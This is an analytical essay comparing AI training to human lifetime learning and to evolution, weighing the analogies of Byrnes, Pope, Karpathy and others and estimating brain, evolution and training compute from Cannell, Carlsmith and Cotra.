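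*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi et al., 2026) gives some support to this. Its networks solve memory tasks by chaining copies of one module, adding one copy for each harder version of the task. When the connections between modules were trained directly, the number of trained values grew with every module. When a small network generated the connections instead, that number stayed nearly constant. But these networks consist of repeated parts, which makes them unusually easy to generate from a compact rule, and no one knows how much of a human brain is equally repetitive.

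A good start didn't make the networks of Shuvaev and colleagues learn faster. On the photographs, a compressed network began at a higher accuracy than a randomly initialised one, then improved along the same curve. On the digits, the researchers shuffled the generated weights, which destroyed the network's innate ability and left only the overall mix of strong and weak connections. This network started at chance but learned markedly faster than usual, so even a few numbers describing the typical size of the weights can speed up learning.

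The innate structure helped with one new task and slowed learning on another. A network that inherited its wiring from the photographs learned to read house numbers in about one pass through the data instead of twenty, as fast as a network that started with all the trained weights. But a network that inherited its wiring from handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing more slowly than one with random weights. This second result resembles the one-weight example, where the tuned prior was a handicap after the right value had changed.

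An older experiment suggests that networks can learn better when their genes describe a process of development, using compact wiring rules, than when their genes list each connection. In *On the Relationships between Generative Encodings, Regularity, and Learning Abilities*, Tonelli and Mouret (2013) compared the two kinds of network by evolving small ones that could keep learning during their lifetimes.

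### How learning guides evolution

In the experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues, what the large network learns goes directly back into the small one, which they acknowledge is unrealistic. Real genomes don't receive copies of what a brain has learned. But learning can still influence which genes spread, an idea known as the *Baldwin effect*.

Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan demonstrated it in a 1987 simulation. Each simulated animal has 20 connections and benefits only if all 20 are set correctly. If genes fix every connection, evolution must find one combination among 2^20, or about a million. An animal with 19 correct settings does no better than one with none, so selection cannot favor partial progress, and the correct combination has to arise by chance.

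Hinton and Nowlan therefore added genes that leave a connection open. An animal with open connections tries random settings for them, up to 1,000 times in its life, and stops if it finds the right combination. The sooner it succeeds, the more offspring it is likely to have. An animal born with ten correct connections and ten open ones has 1,024 possible combinations, which gives it about a 62% chance of success. An animal born with fifteen correct connections and five open ones has only 32, and will almost certainly succeed early in life.

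Every additional correct gene now shortens the search, so selection can improve the population step by step. In the simulation, the genes for wrong settings died out. Many connections stayed open to learning, because animals that learn quickly gain little from having the last few settings fixed at birth.

Hinton and Nowlan's simulation complicates Cannell's premise about evolution, because he counts evolution and lifetime learning separately. In the simulation, evolution finds the solution only with the help of trials animals make during their lives. The prior that a newborn inherits then depends partly on computation in its ancestors' brains.

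### Counting updates

Cannell also points out that a brain's 10^11 cycles by the age of 30 roughly match the number of generations since our single-celled ancestors. But the number of updates doesn't measure how much a learner gains from each one. In the one-weight example, the first observation halves the learner's variance and the millionth reduces it by a millionth. By Cannell's estimates, a person takes in 10^16 bits of sensory data by 30, or 100,000 bits per cycle, while selection may add only a bit or a few dozen bits per generation. So if raw input were the right measure, the matching counts would greatly understate how much faster brains learn than evolution does.

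Raw input is a poor measure, though, because two cycles a hundredth of a second apart deliver almost the same scene. Cannell also notes that neurons fire about once per second on average, so most synapses receive no signal in most cycles. A generation, by contrast, draws on the whole lives of everyone in the population.

Most of the 10^11 generations Zador counts also came before there were any brains. He dates our early vertebrate ancestors to about 500 million years ago. If generations have lasted a year on average since then, there have been 5 × 10^8 of them, or half a percent of the total. Selection on single cells produced much of the chemistry that neurons use, but it could not have tuned a brain's expectations about faces or predators.

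### Words heard and tokens read

If people inherit a strong prior, they should need less data than a network that starts from random weights, and they do seem to, at least in language. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that companies typically train large language models on trillions of words. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train language models on a child-sized amount of text. Its two standard tracks allow up to 10 million and up to 100 million words (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026).

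One trillion words is 10,000 times the larger BabyLM limit. Goodale and colleagues put the gap between children and modern language models at five to six orders of magnitude, which corresponds to 100 million words for children and 10 to 100 trillion for models. The gap is considerably smaller for adults. Cannell estimates a person processes 3 billion words by age 30, including speech, reading and inner monologue.

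Hosseini, Schrimpf and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Neural Network Language Models Predict Human Brain Responses to Language*, report that models can predict these responses even after a developmentally realistic amount of training. This slightly weakens the imaging evidence that Cannell cites, because if a model with so little training also resembles the cortex, the resemblance is a poor measure of how far training has gone. Conversation has been harder to teach with small training sets. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) found that neither training on dialogue nor reinforcement learning inspired by child development was sufficient.

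BabyLM models are also an imperfect stand-in for children. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the training text in BabyLM's first edition was of a kind a child might plausibly encounter, and the rest included sources such as Wikipedia. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) raises the more basic problem that, with so little data, what a model learns depends mostly on its architecture, optimizer and starting weights. A BabyLM that succeeds therefore shows that the data are sufficient for a learner with that model's biases, but children may have different biases.

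### Why children need fewer words

The gap has three main explanations. Children may start with a better prior, learn more from each observation, or receive richer input than a word count suggests. All three could be true, and each has different consequences for comparing compute.

McCoy and Griffiths's experiment isolates the effect of the starting point better than most, because their two networks differed in nothing else. On formal languages, a good start reduced the data needed by a factor of about ten. It gave almost no advantage on the full English corpus, but the outer loop had prepared the network for strings made from at most ten symbols, and the corpus had a vocabulary of about 17,000. Evolution has had far longer to prepare human brains for human lives. The experiment therefore doesn't put an upper limit on how much data an inherited prior could save, but nobody has yet shown that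 such a prior could account for a factor of 10,000.

A learner can also get more from its data by computing more. In the one-weight example, a Bayesian with the general prior reaches 1.45 after four observations. A gradient-descent learner that corrects a tenth of each error reaches only 0.62 after seeing the same observations once. If it goes through them four times, it reaches 1.46, using four times as much computation and no new data. Further passes take it towards 1.80, because it starts to fit the noise. *Regularization*, such as a penalty on large weights, can keep it near the Bayesian answer however long it trains.

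Averaging the predictions of many networks is another way to use more computation to improve accuracy. The long-run sampler of Izmailov and colleagues did this and beat a single SGD network on ordinary test photographs without any extra training data. An ensemble of separately trained networks also averages predictions, with much less computation. Yang and Piantadosi's Bayesian model learns a formal language from a small number of examples but needs a lot of computation, taking between one minute and seven days per language. McCoy and Griffiths's network saves both data and time on each new language, taking at most two and a half minutes, but only after an outer loop has trained it on thousands of others.

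Cannell's figures suggest that brains may also use more computation to learn from less data. He estimates that the language areas of the cortex perform 10^24 operations by age 30 and process the equivalent of 6 × 10^9 tokens, the words and parts of words that language models read. For Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, his figures are 6 × 10^23 operations and 10^12 tokens. By these estimates, the brain would use nearly 300 times as much computation per token as Chinchilla. This ratio is only suggestive, since these areas do other work too, and nobody knows whether the extra operations improve learning.

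The third explanation is that children don't learn from words alone. They see what people are talking about, and they can act and watch the results. *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish* draws the same contrast, describing the networks that researchers usually compare with animals as disembodied and passive. If we count bits instead of words, a person gets more data than a language model does. Cannell estimates that a person receives 10^16 bits of mostly visual input by age 30, compared with 10^13 bits in Chinchilla's training text. Most of those visual bits have little to do with grammar, so they can't simply replace missing sentences, but they may well help a child work out what words mean.

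If children need fewer words because they compute more per word, Cannell's lifetime count already includes the extra work. If they have richer input, his count may still be right, but a comparison based on words alone would make the brain's learning look more efficient than it is. An inherited prior is the biggest problem for his count, which covers only the child's lifetime and so leaves out the earlier computation that produced the prior.

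## Which biological process corresponds to training a network

Whether a comparison of compute should include the compute that produced the prior depends on which biological process training corresponds to. Cannell compares training with one lifetime of learning. Others compare it with evolution, and compare a lifetime of learning with *in-context learning*, in which a trained model adapts to the text in its input (the *context*) while its weights stay the same. Some people think training is a bit of both. Each cell in the table gives the biological item and then its artificial counterpart.

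| Mapping | Prior | Data | Update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training as lifetime learning | Genome = training code | One life's experience = training text | Synaptic plasticity = SGD | Adult brain = trained network |
| Training as evolution: outer level | Early gene pool = random starting weights | Ancestors' lives = training text | Natural selection = SGD | Newborn brain = trained network |
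| Training as evolution: inner level | Newborn brain = trained network | One life's experience = context | Synaptic plasticity = in-context learning | Adult brain = network's state after reading the context |
| Training as a mixture | Gene pool and genome = code and random weights | Ancestors' and individual's experience = training text | Selection and plasticity = SGD | Partly educated brain = trained network |

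The evolution mapping takes two rows because it is hierarchical. The result of the outer level is the prior for the inner one.

### The genome as source code

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that training a network corresponds to learning within a lifetime. He compares the genome to the code for training and running a program that plays Pac-Man, lifetime learning to training the program, and an adult's thoughts and actions to what the trained program does. In this comparison, evolution's only counterpart is the engineers who wrote the code.

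Byrnes is predicting how people will build human-level AI, but his main reason is about what automated search does well. It works best on algorithms that run quickly, so that the search can test them millions of times, and that are too complicated for people to write. An image classifier meets both conditions, since it can run thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shapes and colours of trucks. Testing a learning algorithm, however, can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and its principles are fairly simple, such as gradient descent or the expectation that things stay close together in space and time.

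People design the learning algorithm, which then sets the network's weights. Byrnes points out that engineers developed every well-known method this way. Even for AlphaStar, which had a complicated training procedure, automated search chose at most the values of some settings. The brain's learning algorithm, by contrast, evolved without a designer.

Byrnes also stresses that people never stop learning. Someone working on a hard question builds on what they figured out a few minutes earlier, and without that they would be like an amnesiac. GPT-3, the language model he discusses, doesn't update its weights while answering. Comparing its training to a person's lifetime of learning therefore means imagining someone who learns in childhood but whose brain connections never change in adulthood.

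Byrnes acknowledges one possible exception to his rule that people design learning algorithms. GPT-3's later layers can use the results of its earlier layers, so in a sense the trained model is itself a learning algorithm, and gradient descent produced it. He doesn't count this because he doubts that this kind of learning is enough for human-level AI, but the mapping of training to evolution depends on this exception.

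### What evolution discards

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Quintin Pope objects to treating evolution as the counterpart of training a network. He writes that in most species, each generation performs billions of steps of learning, but what it learns is lost when it dies, and it passes on only a slight change in its genes. Human culture changed this by letting each generation hand some of its knowledge to the next.

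Pope compares the speeds of cultural and biological evolution with a rough calculation. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes about 1.2 billion updates in that time. If culture preserves a ten-thousandth of what they learn, it passes on the equivalent of about 120,000 updates per generation, while natural selection takes one step. Pope concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast.

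This assumes that a brain update and a generation of selection are worth about the same, although Pope thinks the brain update is probably worth more. Neither is a good unit of learning, for the reasons given earlier about counting updates. But even if a generation of selection were worth a thousand brain updates, culture would still be 120 times as fast.

AI developers put most of their compute into one long run and keep the weights. They don't imitate evolution by starting millions of learners from scratch, running each for billions of steps, deleting them all and then slightly adjusting the design. When researchers have tried training with an inner and an outer loop, the inner loop has been much smaller than evolution's. The original version of MAML, the method McCoy and Griffiths used, put 10 to 40 times as much compute into the inner loop as into the outer one. According to Pope's essay,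 later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop's compute.

Pope concedes that developers train each new AI from scratch, which also discards earlier learning, but he argues that little is lost because each leading model uses several times as much compute as the one before. If the factor is four, all the earlier models together used only a third as much compute as the latest, so reusing their training perfectly would be like making the latest run a third longer.

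### Did animals pass on what they learned?

One critic replied that Pope had evolutionary history wrong, because animals passed on learned behaviour long before humans did. Young animals imitate their parents. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which could let the young copy a great deal of behaviour. If animals could already pass on behaviour this way, a missing ability to pass it on can't explain why human culture began growing rapidly so late. The critic suggested that culture was a second evolutionary process, in which ideas improved as they spread between brains.

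A commenter replied that such channels are far weaker than speech, and that imitation shows how to do something but not why it works. They proposed rewording Pope's claim to say that animals may pass on some of what they learn, but later generations don't keep improving on it. This version is easier to defend and keeps most of the contrast with training, where every update builds on the last.

The objection still exposes a gap in the evolution mapping. Culture gives a newborn something that comes neither from its genes nor from its own discoveries. In AI, the closest counterpart is the training text, in which people recorded much of what they had learned. Natural selection had no such text, but the lifetime mapping accounts for it, because children and language models both learn from other people's accumulated knowledge.

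Another critic thought Pope was asking for too close a parallel, and argued that differences between two processes weaken an inference from one to the other but rarely invalidate it. The critic added that if each person counts as a freshly trained system, the description leaves out evolution entirely.

Pope answered that the number of similarities matters less than how the causes fit together. For example, more optimization leads to more progress in both AI and evolution. This produces a fairly steady trend in AI training, but it produced a sudden jump in human evolution because culture made about a billion times more optimization usable in a short time. Pope thinks the brain is a better source of evidence about AI. For instance, people learn from far less data than GPT-4 was trained on, so a more data-efficient design must be possible.

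He also accepted that evolution doesn't matter once the training data, the conditions and the learning rule are fixed, because how they came about makes no difference to a learner. That seems right about how the learner behaves, but it doesn't settle which computation to count. If evolution had taken ten times as long to produce the same newborn brain, the child would learn in the same way, but the total computation, evolution included, would be about ten times as large. Pope's answer therefore supports the lifetime mapping as a description of learning, but it doesn't show that the mapping's compute figure is the right one to use.

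### Pretraining as a crude kind of evolution

The case for matching training to evolution has become stronger as language models have got better at in-context learning. In *AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI employee, why AI shouldn't learn everything from scratch as a growing animal does. Karpathy replied, much as Zador does, that animals are born with a great deal built in.

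A network with random weights has no useful starting point, so something has to provide one. Karpathy thinks pretraining does this, and calls it "crappy evolution". Developers can then train the network further with reinforcement learning, which wouldn't work if it started from random weights.

Patel objected that a genome can't list a brain's connections, so evolution gives us an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining puts the knowledge itself into the weights. Karpathy agreed that they differ in this way, but said that pretraining both stores facts and builds circuits for things like in-context learning, and that only the circuits resemble what evolution gave us. He suspects that the stored facts hold models back, and would like to remove many of them and keep a "cognitive core", which he thinks could be very capable with only a billion weights.

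In Patel's version of the mapping, gradient descent produces in-context learning as evolution produced lifetime learning, and in both cases the new kind of learning works by a different process from the one that created it. Karpathy wasn't sure that in-context learning works differently from gradient descent. He recalled research in which a network learned to fit straight lines to pairs of numbers in its context, and its weights somewhat resembled a gradient-descent procedure. The mapping doesn't really depend on this, because an outer process can produce an inner one that works the same way.

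The mapping also allows a partial answer to Pope. A language model adapts to each training text as it reads, then loses that adaptation when an unrelated text begins, keeping only a small change to its weights. In this sense, pretraining also runs a huge number of short-lived learners and discards most of what they learned.

Training carries much more information into the network than evolution carries into the genome, though, because training uses the error on every token and selection uses only births and deaths. Training is like editing a genome in response to every mistake an animal makes.

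### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

If training a network corresponds to evolution, then in-context learning is the counterpart of lifetime learning. To keep Cannell's first two premises, someone would then have to show that in-context learning also approximates Bayesian inference.

There is a good argument that it should, at least under ideal conditions. Suppose that each training text comes from a hidden task, such as translating or listing capital cities. Language models learn to predict the next token, and their loss is minus the log of the probability they gave to the token that actually came next. The prediction with the lowest average loss is

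P(next | context) = sum over all tasks of P(next | task) × P(task | context)

The last factor is the posterior probability of the task given the context. The prior is each task's frequency in the training texts. A network that minimizes this loss must therefore make Bayesian predictions, even though nobody programmed it to use Bayes' rule.

Suppose each training text records the tosses of one coin drawn from a bag in which half the coins are two-headed and the rest are fair. After a context of three heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed is 8/9, so the best estimate of the probability of another head is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18, or about 94%. A network that ignored the context would give heads a probability of 75%, the average for the two kinds of coin, and its expected loss on that toss would be 0.134 nats higher.

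The transformer that Lake and colleagues trained on the number game shows that this can happen in practice, at least in its behaviour. Internally, such a network might even run gradient descent, which gave the Bayesian answer in the one-weight example when the learning rates were right.

For a large language model, the argument is weaker. Real text doesn't come with a list of hidden tasks, and SGD may stop well short of the lowest possible loss. Developers also follow pretraining with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of accurate prediction of text. Karpathy told Patel that models' outputs have much less variety than human writing, and that ChatGPT tells only about three different jokes. An accurate predictor of text would tell each joke about as often as people do. So even if pretraining produces a nearly Bayesian predictor, the finished model may not be one.

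### A test that needs no prior

A language model is hard to compare with the correct posterior because nobody knows its prior. One test avoids this problem by checking a property that every Bayesian learner has when the order of the observations doesn't matter. The learner's current prediction must equal the average of its possible predictions one step later, weighted by the probability it assigns to each next observation. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

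After three heads, the learner with the bag of coins gives the next toss a 17/18 chance of being heads. If it is heads, the prediction for the toss after that rises to 33/34. If it is tails, the coin must be fair and the prediction falls to 1/2. The average is

17/18 × 33/34 + 1/18 × 1/2 = 17/18

so the learner doesn't expect its own prediction to drift. Now take a learner that predicts heads with probability 70% after a head and 40% after a tail. After a head, its average prediction one step later is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.61. It expects to change its mind in a known direction, which a Bayesian who thought the order irrelevant would never do.

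An experimenter can run this test on a language model by having it continue a sequence many times and checking whether its predictions drift on average. The test helps answer the objection that anyone can call a system Bayesian by choosing a convenient prior, because a clear failure rules out every prior. But passing proves little, since a learner that always predicts 50% also passes. The test also doesn't apply when order matters. The learner that failed would be exactly right about a machine where each outcome depended on the previous one, and word order nearly always matters in ordinary text.

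### Somewhere in between

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that pretraining has no human counterpart. When Patel suggested childhood and evolution, Sutskever said that pretraining "tries to play the role of both" but differs a lot from each. He said a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's data and knows much less, but understands what they know more deeply.

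Sutskever also tried to separate what evolution gives us from how well we learn. An inherited prior could explain why people see and move so well, because these abilities mattered to their ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming reliably, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He concluded that humans probably have a better general way of learning. If so, evolution's main contribution was an algorithm, which fits Byrnes's comparison with source code. The evidence isn't decisive, because mathematics may draw on abilities that evolved for other purposes.

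Sutskever suspects that evolution also built in a sense of how well things are going. He described a person who lost all emotion after brain damage. The person could still solve puzzles but took hours to choose a pair of socks. Sutskever wasn't sure whether pretraining could supply anything similar. Byrnes also treats this as part of the code, comparing the brain's inborn reward system to the reward function that engineers write.

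Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave Patel the most specific version of the mixed mapping in *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026). He places both pretraining and reinforcement learning between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. He reasons that language models start from random weights and need trillions of words, unlike people, but then adapt well within a context of up to a million tokens.

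Some rough figures fit his view:

| | Human | Counterpart in the lifetime mapping | Counterpart in the evolution mapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited information | Genome: 6 × 10^9 bits | Training code: 3 × 10^6 bits | Trained weights: 10^12 bits |
| Language in one lifetime | 6 × 10^9 tokens by age 30 | Training text: 1.5 × 10^13 tokens | Context: 10^6 tokens |

The code figure is based on nanochat, a small chatbot project by Karpathy, with about 8,000 lines at an assumed 40 characters each. It excludes the software libraries nanochat relies on. The figures for weights and training text are for a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, which Patel used as an example. The number of tokens in a human lifetime is Cannell's estimate.

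In both rows, the human value lies between the two artificial ones, and each mapping is off by a factor of more than a hundred. By this measure, the training text contains as much language as 2,500 people process by the age of 30, while a million-token context holds less than one person processes in two days. Karpathy likewise compares the context to working memory. He thinks people move the day's experiences into longer-term storage while they sleep, and that language models have no equivalent step.

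Patel suggested another measure, the amount stored per token. Llama 3's weights hold about 0.07 bits for each token of training text, whereas its temporary memory of the context grows by 320 kilobytes per token, around 35 million times as much. This ratio exaggerates how much richer in-context learning is than training. Most of that memory can't be new information, because choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The rest is working space that makes the context easy for the model to use.

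### How far the choice moves the compute figure

The lifetime mapping preserves how learning gradually changes connections under existing rules, and it counts culture as part of the data. It leaves out a newborn brain's detailed expectations, which random weights lack. The evolution mapping includes those expectations, and it has one learning process producing another. But it has no equivalent of the genome's small size, and its "lifetime" is far too short. The mixed mapping fits the sizes better than either, but only because it leaves the proportions of evolution and lifetime learning unspecified.

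Comparing training to evolution instead of a human lifetime raises the estimate of biological compute by about sixteen orders of magnitude. By Cannell's method of counting, a human brain with 10^14 synapses performs about 10^25 operations by age 30, while a common estimate for all nervous systems over evolutionary history is around 10^41.

The mixed mapping doesn't give a specific figure between those for evolution and a lifetime. If training corresponds to both processes together, their figures should be added, and the lifetime figure is too small to change the total noticeably. If training corresponds to something between the two, the figure could be almost anything in that range.

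The ratios of computation also don't match if we compare training to evolution and reading a context to a lifetime. Evolution took about 10^16 times as much computation as one lifetime. Training on 15 trillion tokens takes only about 45 million times as much as reading a million-token context, if training needs three times the computation per token and we ignore the extra computation that long contexts require.

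Pope would say that evolution's total is so large mainly because evolution was wasteful, so we can learn little from it about how much compute a better process needs. That is a reason to prefer the lifetime figure, but it depends on a judgement about efficiency that doesn't follow from any of the mappings. Until someone justifies that judgement, a training run of 10^26 operations could count as ten human lifetimes of compute or as one part in 10^15 of evolution's total.

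## Estimates of the compute used by brains, evolution and AI training

The estimates of about 10^25 operations for a human lifetime and 10^41 for evolution each come from multiplying a few rough numbers. A reasonable change to one of those numbers can change the result by a factor of a hundred. This uncertainty matters most for the lifetime estimate, because the largest AI training runs now use a similar amount of compute.

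### One human lifetime

Cannell estimates that an adult brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, and that a 30-year-old's brain has been working for about 10^9 seconds. At 100 operations per synapse per second, the total is

2 × 10^14 × 10^2 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^25,

which his table gives as 10^25. But 100 per second is roughly the fastest a synapse can work. At the average firing rate of about once per second, the total is only 2 × 10^23.

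Cannell knows this, and reaches the higher figure by converting synaptic events into chip operations. Synaptic events are *sparse*, meaning they happen only when a neuron fires. AI chips mostly do *dense* arithmetic, multiplying every weight by its input at every step, even when the input is zero. To imitate a synapse that might be active in any hundredth of a second, a chip would do 100 multiplications per second, about 99 of them by zero. Cannell therefore treats 10^14 sparse events per second as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 dense operations per second.

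This is a fair estimate of the compute today's chips would need to imitate a brain. It is less clear that the estimate measures what the brain itself does, because a chip that skipped operations on zeros could do the same job with a hundredth of the arithmetic.

Cannell also argues that the true figure can't be much higher, because the brain runs on about 10 watts. He estimates that reliably flipping a switch takes at least around 10^−18 joules in practice. Ten watts would then allow 10^19 flips per second, or 1,000 for each of the 10^16 operations in his estimate. A digital chip probably needs hundreds of flips for even a low-precision multiplication, so a brain that worked the same way couldn't do many more operations than he estimates. But synapses aren't digital and might multiply with less energy.

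*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report published by the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates how fast a computer would have to be to perform tasks as well as a brain. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimation. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough.

He estimates that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 signals per second. These figures alone give a range of 10^13 to 2 × 10^15 signals per second, or 10^22 to 2 × 10^24 over 10^9 seconds. Even the top of this range is below Cannell's total, because it counts signals and not the dense arithmetic needed to imitate them.

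Ajeya Cotra used Carlsmith's work in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), the best-known forecast based on biological compute. She tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train "transformative" AI, meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her *lifetime anchor* is 10^15 FLOP per second for 10^9 seconds, or 10^24 FLOP. *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* notes that 10^15 is roughly Carlsmith's median.

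Cotra didn't expect 10^24 to be enough, even if a human lifetime was the right comparison. She set the median for this anchor about 1,000 times higher, for several reasons:

- AI systems need more experience. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read.
- Babies may start with an inherited prior that engineers would have to supply by some other means.
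- Her adviser Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions typically took 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture, and Cotra thought training was more like manufacturing a brain than running one.

She still gave the anchor a weight of only 5%. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had used about 10^23 FLOP at a cost of around $1 million, so if a lifetime's worth of compute were enough, some company could already have built transformative AI for a modest investment, but none had. After she adjusted for this, the anchor's median was about 10^28 FLOP, according to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI.

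### Cannell's ranking

Cannell puts much more weight on the lifetime figure, because he thinks the same kind of count ranks animals and AI systems correctly. A selection from his table shows how:

| System | Operations in training | Abilities, in Cannell's summary |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* (a worm) | 10^11 | Those of a roundworm |
| Honey bee | 10^17 | General robot |
| AlexNet (2012) | 5 × 10^17 | Classifies photographs |
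| Cat | 2 × 10^21 | Ambush, play, curiosity |
| Raven | 2 × 10^22 | Tools, plans, self-recognition |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | Many language tasks |
| Human | 10^25 | General intelligence |

A cat has about 1.2 × 10^9 neurons. Multiplying that by an assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, 100 operations per second per synapse and 2 × 10^7 seconds to reach maturity gives 2.4 × 10^21 operations. A raven has 2.2 × 10^9 neurons and takes 10^8 seconds to mature, so its total is 2.2 × 10^22, about nine times the cat's. Most of the difference comes from the raven taking five times as long to mature.

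Training a language model takes about six operations per weight for each token, three times as many as running it. GPT-3 has 1.7 × 10^11 weights and was trained on 3 × 10^11 tokens, so training it took about 6 × 1.7 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11, or 3.1 × 10^23, operations.

Cannell says he chose the examples "semi-randomly", by rough importance and before doing any calculations, and that hundreds more would give essentially the same result. But with one deliberate exception, he chose only successful systems, so the list leaves out others that used a lot of compute and learned little. The exception is the mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which took about 5 × 10^28 operations, equivalent to 5,000 human lifetimes of brain computation, and produced no intelligence.

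The intelligence ranking is also informal. Cannell asks readers to imagine a committee of experts, then supplies the order himself. For the six whole animals in his full table, which also includes a lizard, few people would disagree with it. The trouble is that other measures give the same order:

| Animal | Synapses | Seconds to maturity (for humans, to age 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 10^4 | 10^5 |
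| Honey bee | 10^9 | 10^6 |
| Lizard | 10^10 | 10^7 |
| Cat | 1.2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^7 |
| Raven | 2 × 10^12 | 10^8 |
| Human | 2 × 10^14 | 10^9 |

Synapse count alone or time to maturity alone would rank these animals correctly, so their ranking can't show that the product of the two is the right measure.

The long-finned pilot whale is a harder test. Cannell says that it has 3.7 × 10^10 neurons in its cortex, about two and a half times as many as a person, and matures about 50% faster. If its neurons have as many synapses as ours, its total by maturity is probably somewhat higher than a human's. Cannell attributes humans' greater ability to their culture and to the whale's poorer learning environment, which offers few chances to use tools. Both explanations are plausible, but neither is part of P.

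Comparisons between animals and machines are even looser. Cannell suspects that most people would rank DQN, an early system for playing Atari games, near the honey bee or perhaps the lizard. By his count, it used 4 × 10^15 operations, 25 times fewer than the bee and 2,500 times fewer than the lizard. He places VPT, which plays Minecraft, between the cat and the raven in many respects, although its 5 × 10^22 operations exceed his totals for both. He estimates the animal totals only to within about a factor of ten, so the mismatch for VPT means little. Still, nobody has an independent scale for comparing VPT's abilities with a raven's.

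### All the brains in evolutionary history

Cotra's *evolution anchor* replaces one brain with every brain since the first neurons. She dates these to about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds. For most of that time, she reasons, the typical ancestor was tiny, so she uses nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. She assumes that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any moment, each performing 10^4 FLOP per second:

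10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

At 10^15 FLOP per second each, today's 7 billion people would add about 7 × 10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25. But the human population has been in the billions for only a very small part of evolutionary history.

Cotra and Cannell estimate a worm's computation differently. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra's figure for the worm works out to roughly one operation per synapse per second. Cannell allows 100, which gives 10^6 operations per second for each worm and would raise the evolution total to 10^43. The ratio of 10^16 in the previous section compares Cannell's lifetime figure with Cotra's evolution figure, so it mixes the two methods.

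In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected objections to the estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. Several critics said that it omits the environment, which anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate. The compute this would take depends almost entirely on how detailed the simulation needs to be. Running the hardware needed for Minecraft for a billion years would add about 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which is negligible. Simulating living things atom by atom would take 10^60 FLOP or more.

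Another critic, Ege Erdil, estimated evolution's compute from the Earth's energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules per year. *Landauer's principle* sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At the temperature of space, about 3 kelvin, that budget would allow about 10^47 erasures per year. Erdil then lowered this figure because one FLOP takes hundreds of erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, most of the energy does nothing for evolution, and the Earth is about 100 times as warm as space. His final estimate was roughly 10^36 FLOP per year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

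Ahuja and Schmidt preferred to convert energy into FLOP at the rate that a human brain or a whole human body achieves, which gave upper bounds of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP respectively. Both are reassuringly close to Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, but the work is a draft from a two-month project, and Ahuja and Schmidt say the bounds probably don't include the compute needed to simulate an environment. The difference of a factor of two to five from Cotra's figure also matters little when the objections range over nineteen orders of magnitude.

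Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, says that Cotra's evolution anchor was 10^45 FLOP, but her report gives 10^41. The higher figure matches Erdil's, although Alexander doesn't mention him.

Cotra thought that even 10^41 was probably far more than engineers would need. The size of a worm population depends on the food supply, regardless of how many worms an efficient search would require. Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%, and another 10% to the possibility that training would take more compute than any of her anchors suggested.

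### Training runs since 2020

The compute used to train AI has passed every estimate discussed here for one human lifetime, but is still far below the estimate for evolution. The last three columns divide each model's training compute by a different lifetime estimate.

| Model | Training FLOP | Lifetimes at 2 × 10^23 (average firing rate) | Lifetimes at 10^24 (Cotra) | Lifetimes at 10^25 (Cannell) |
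|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10^23 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.03 |
| PaLM (2022) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 12 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10^25 | 100 | 20 | 2 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | over 10^26 | over 500 | over 100 | over 10 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5 × 10^25 | 250 | 50 | 5 |

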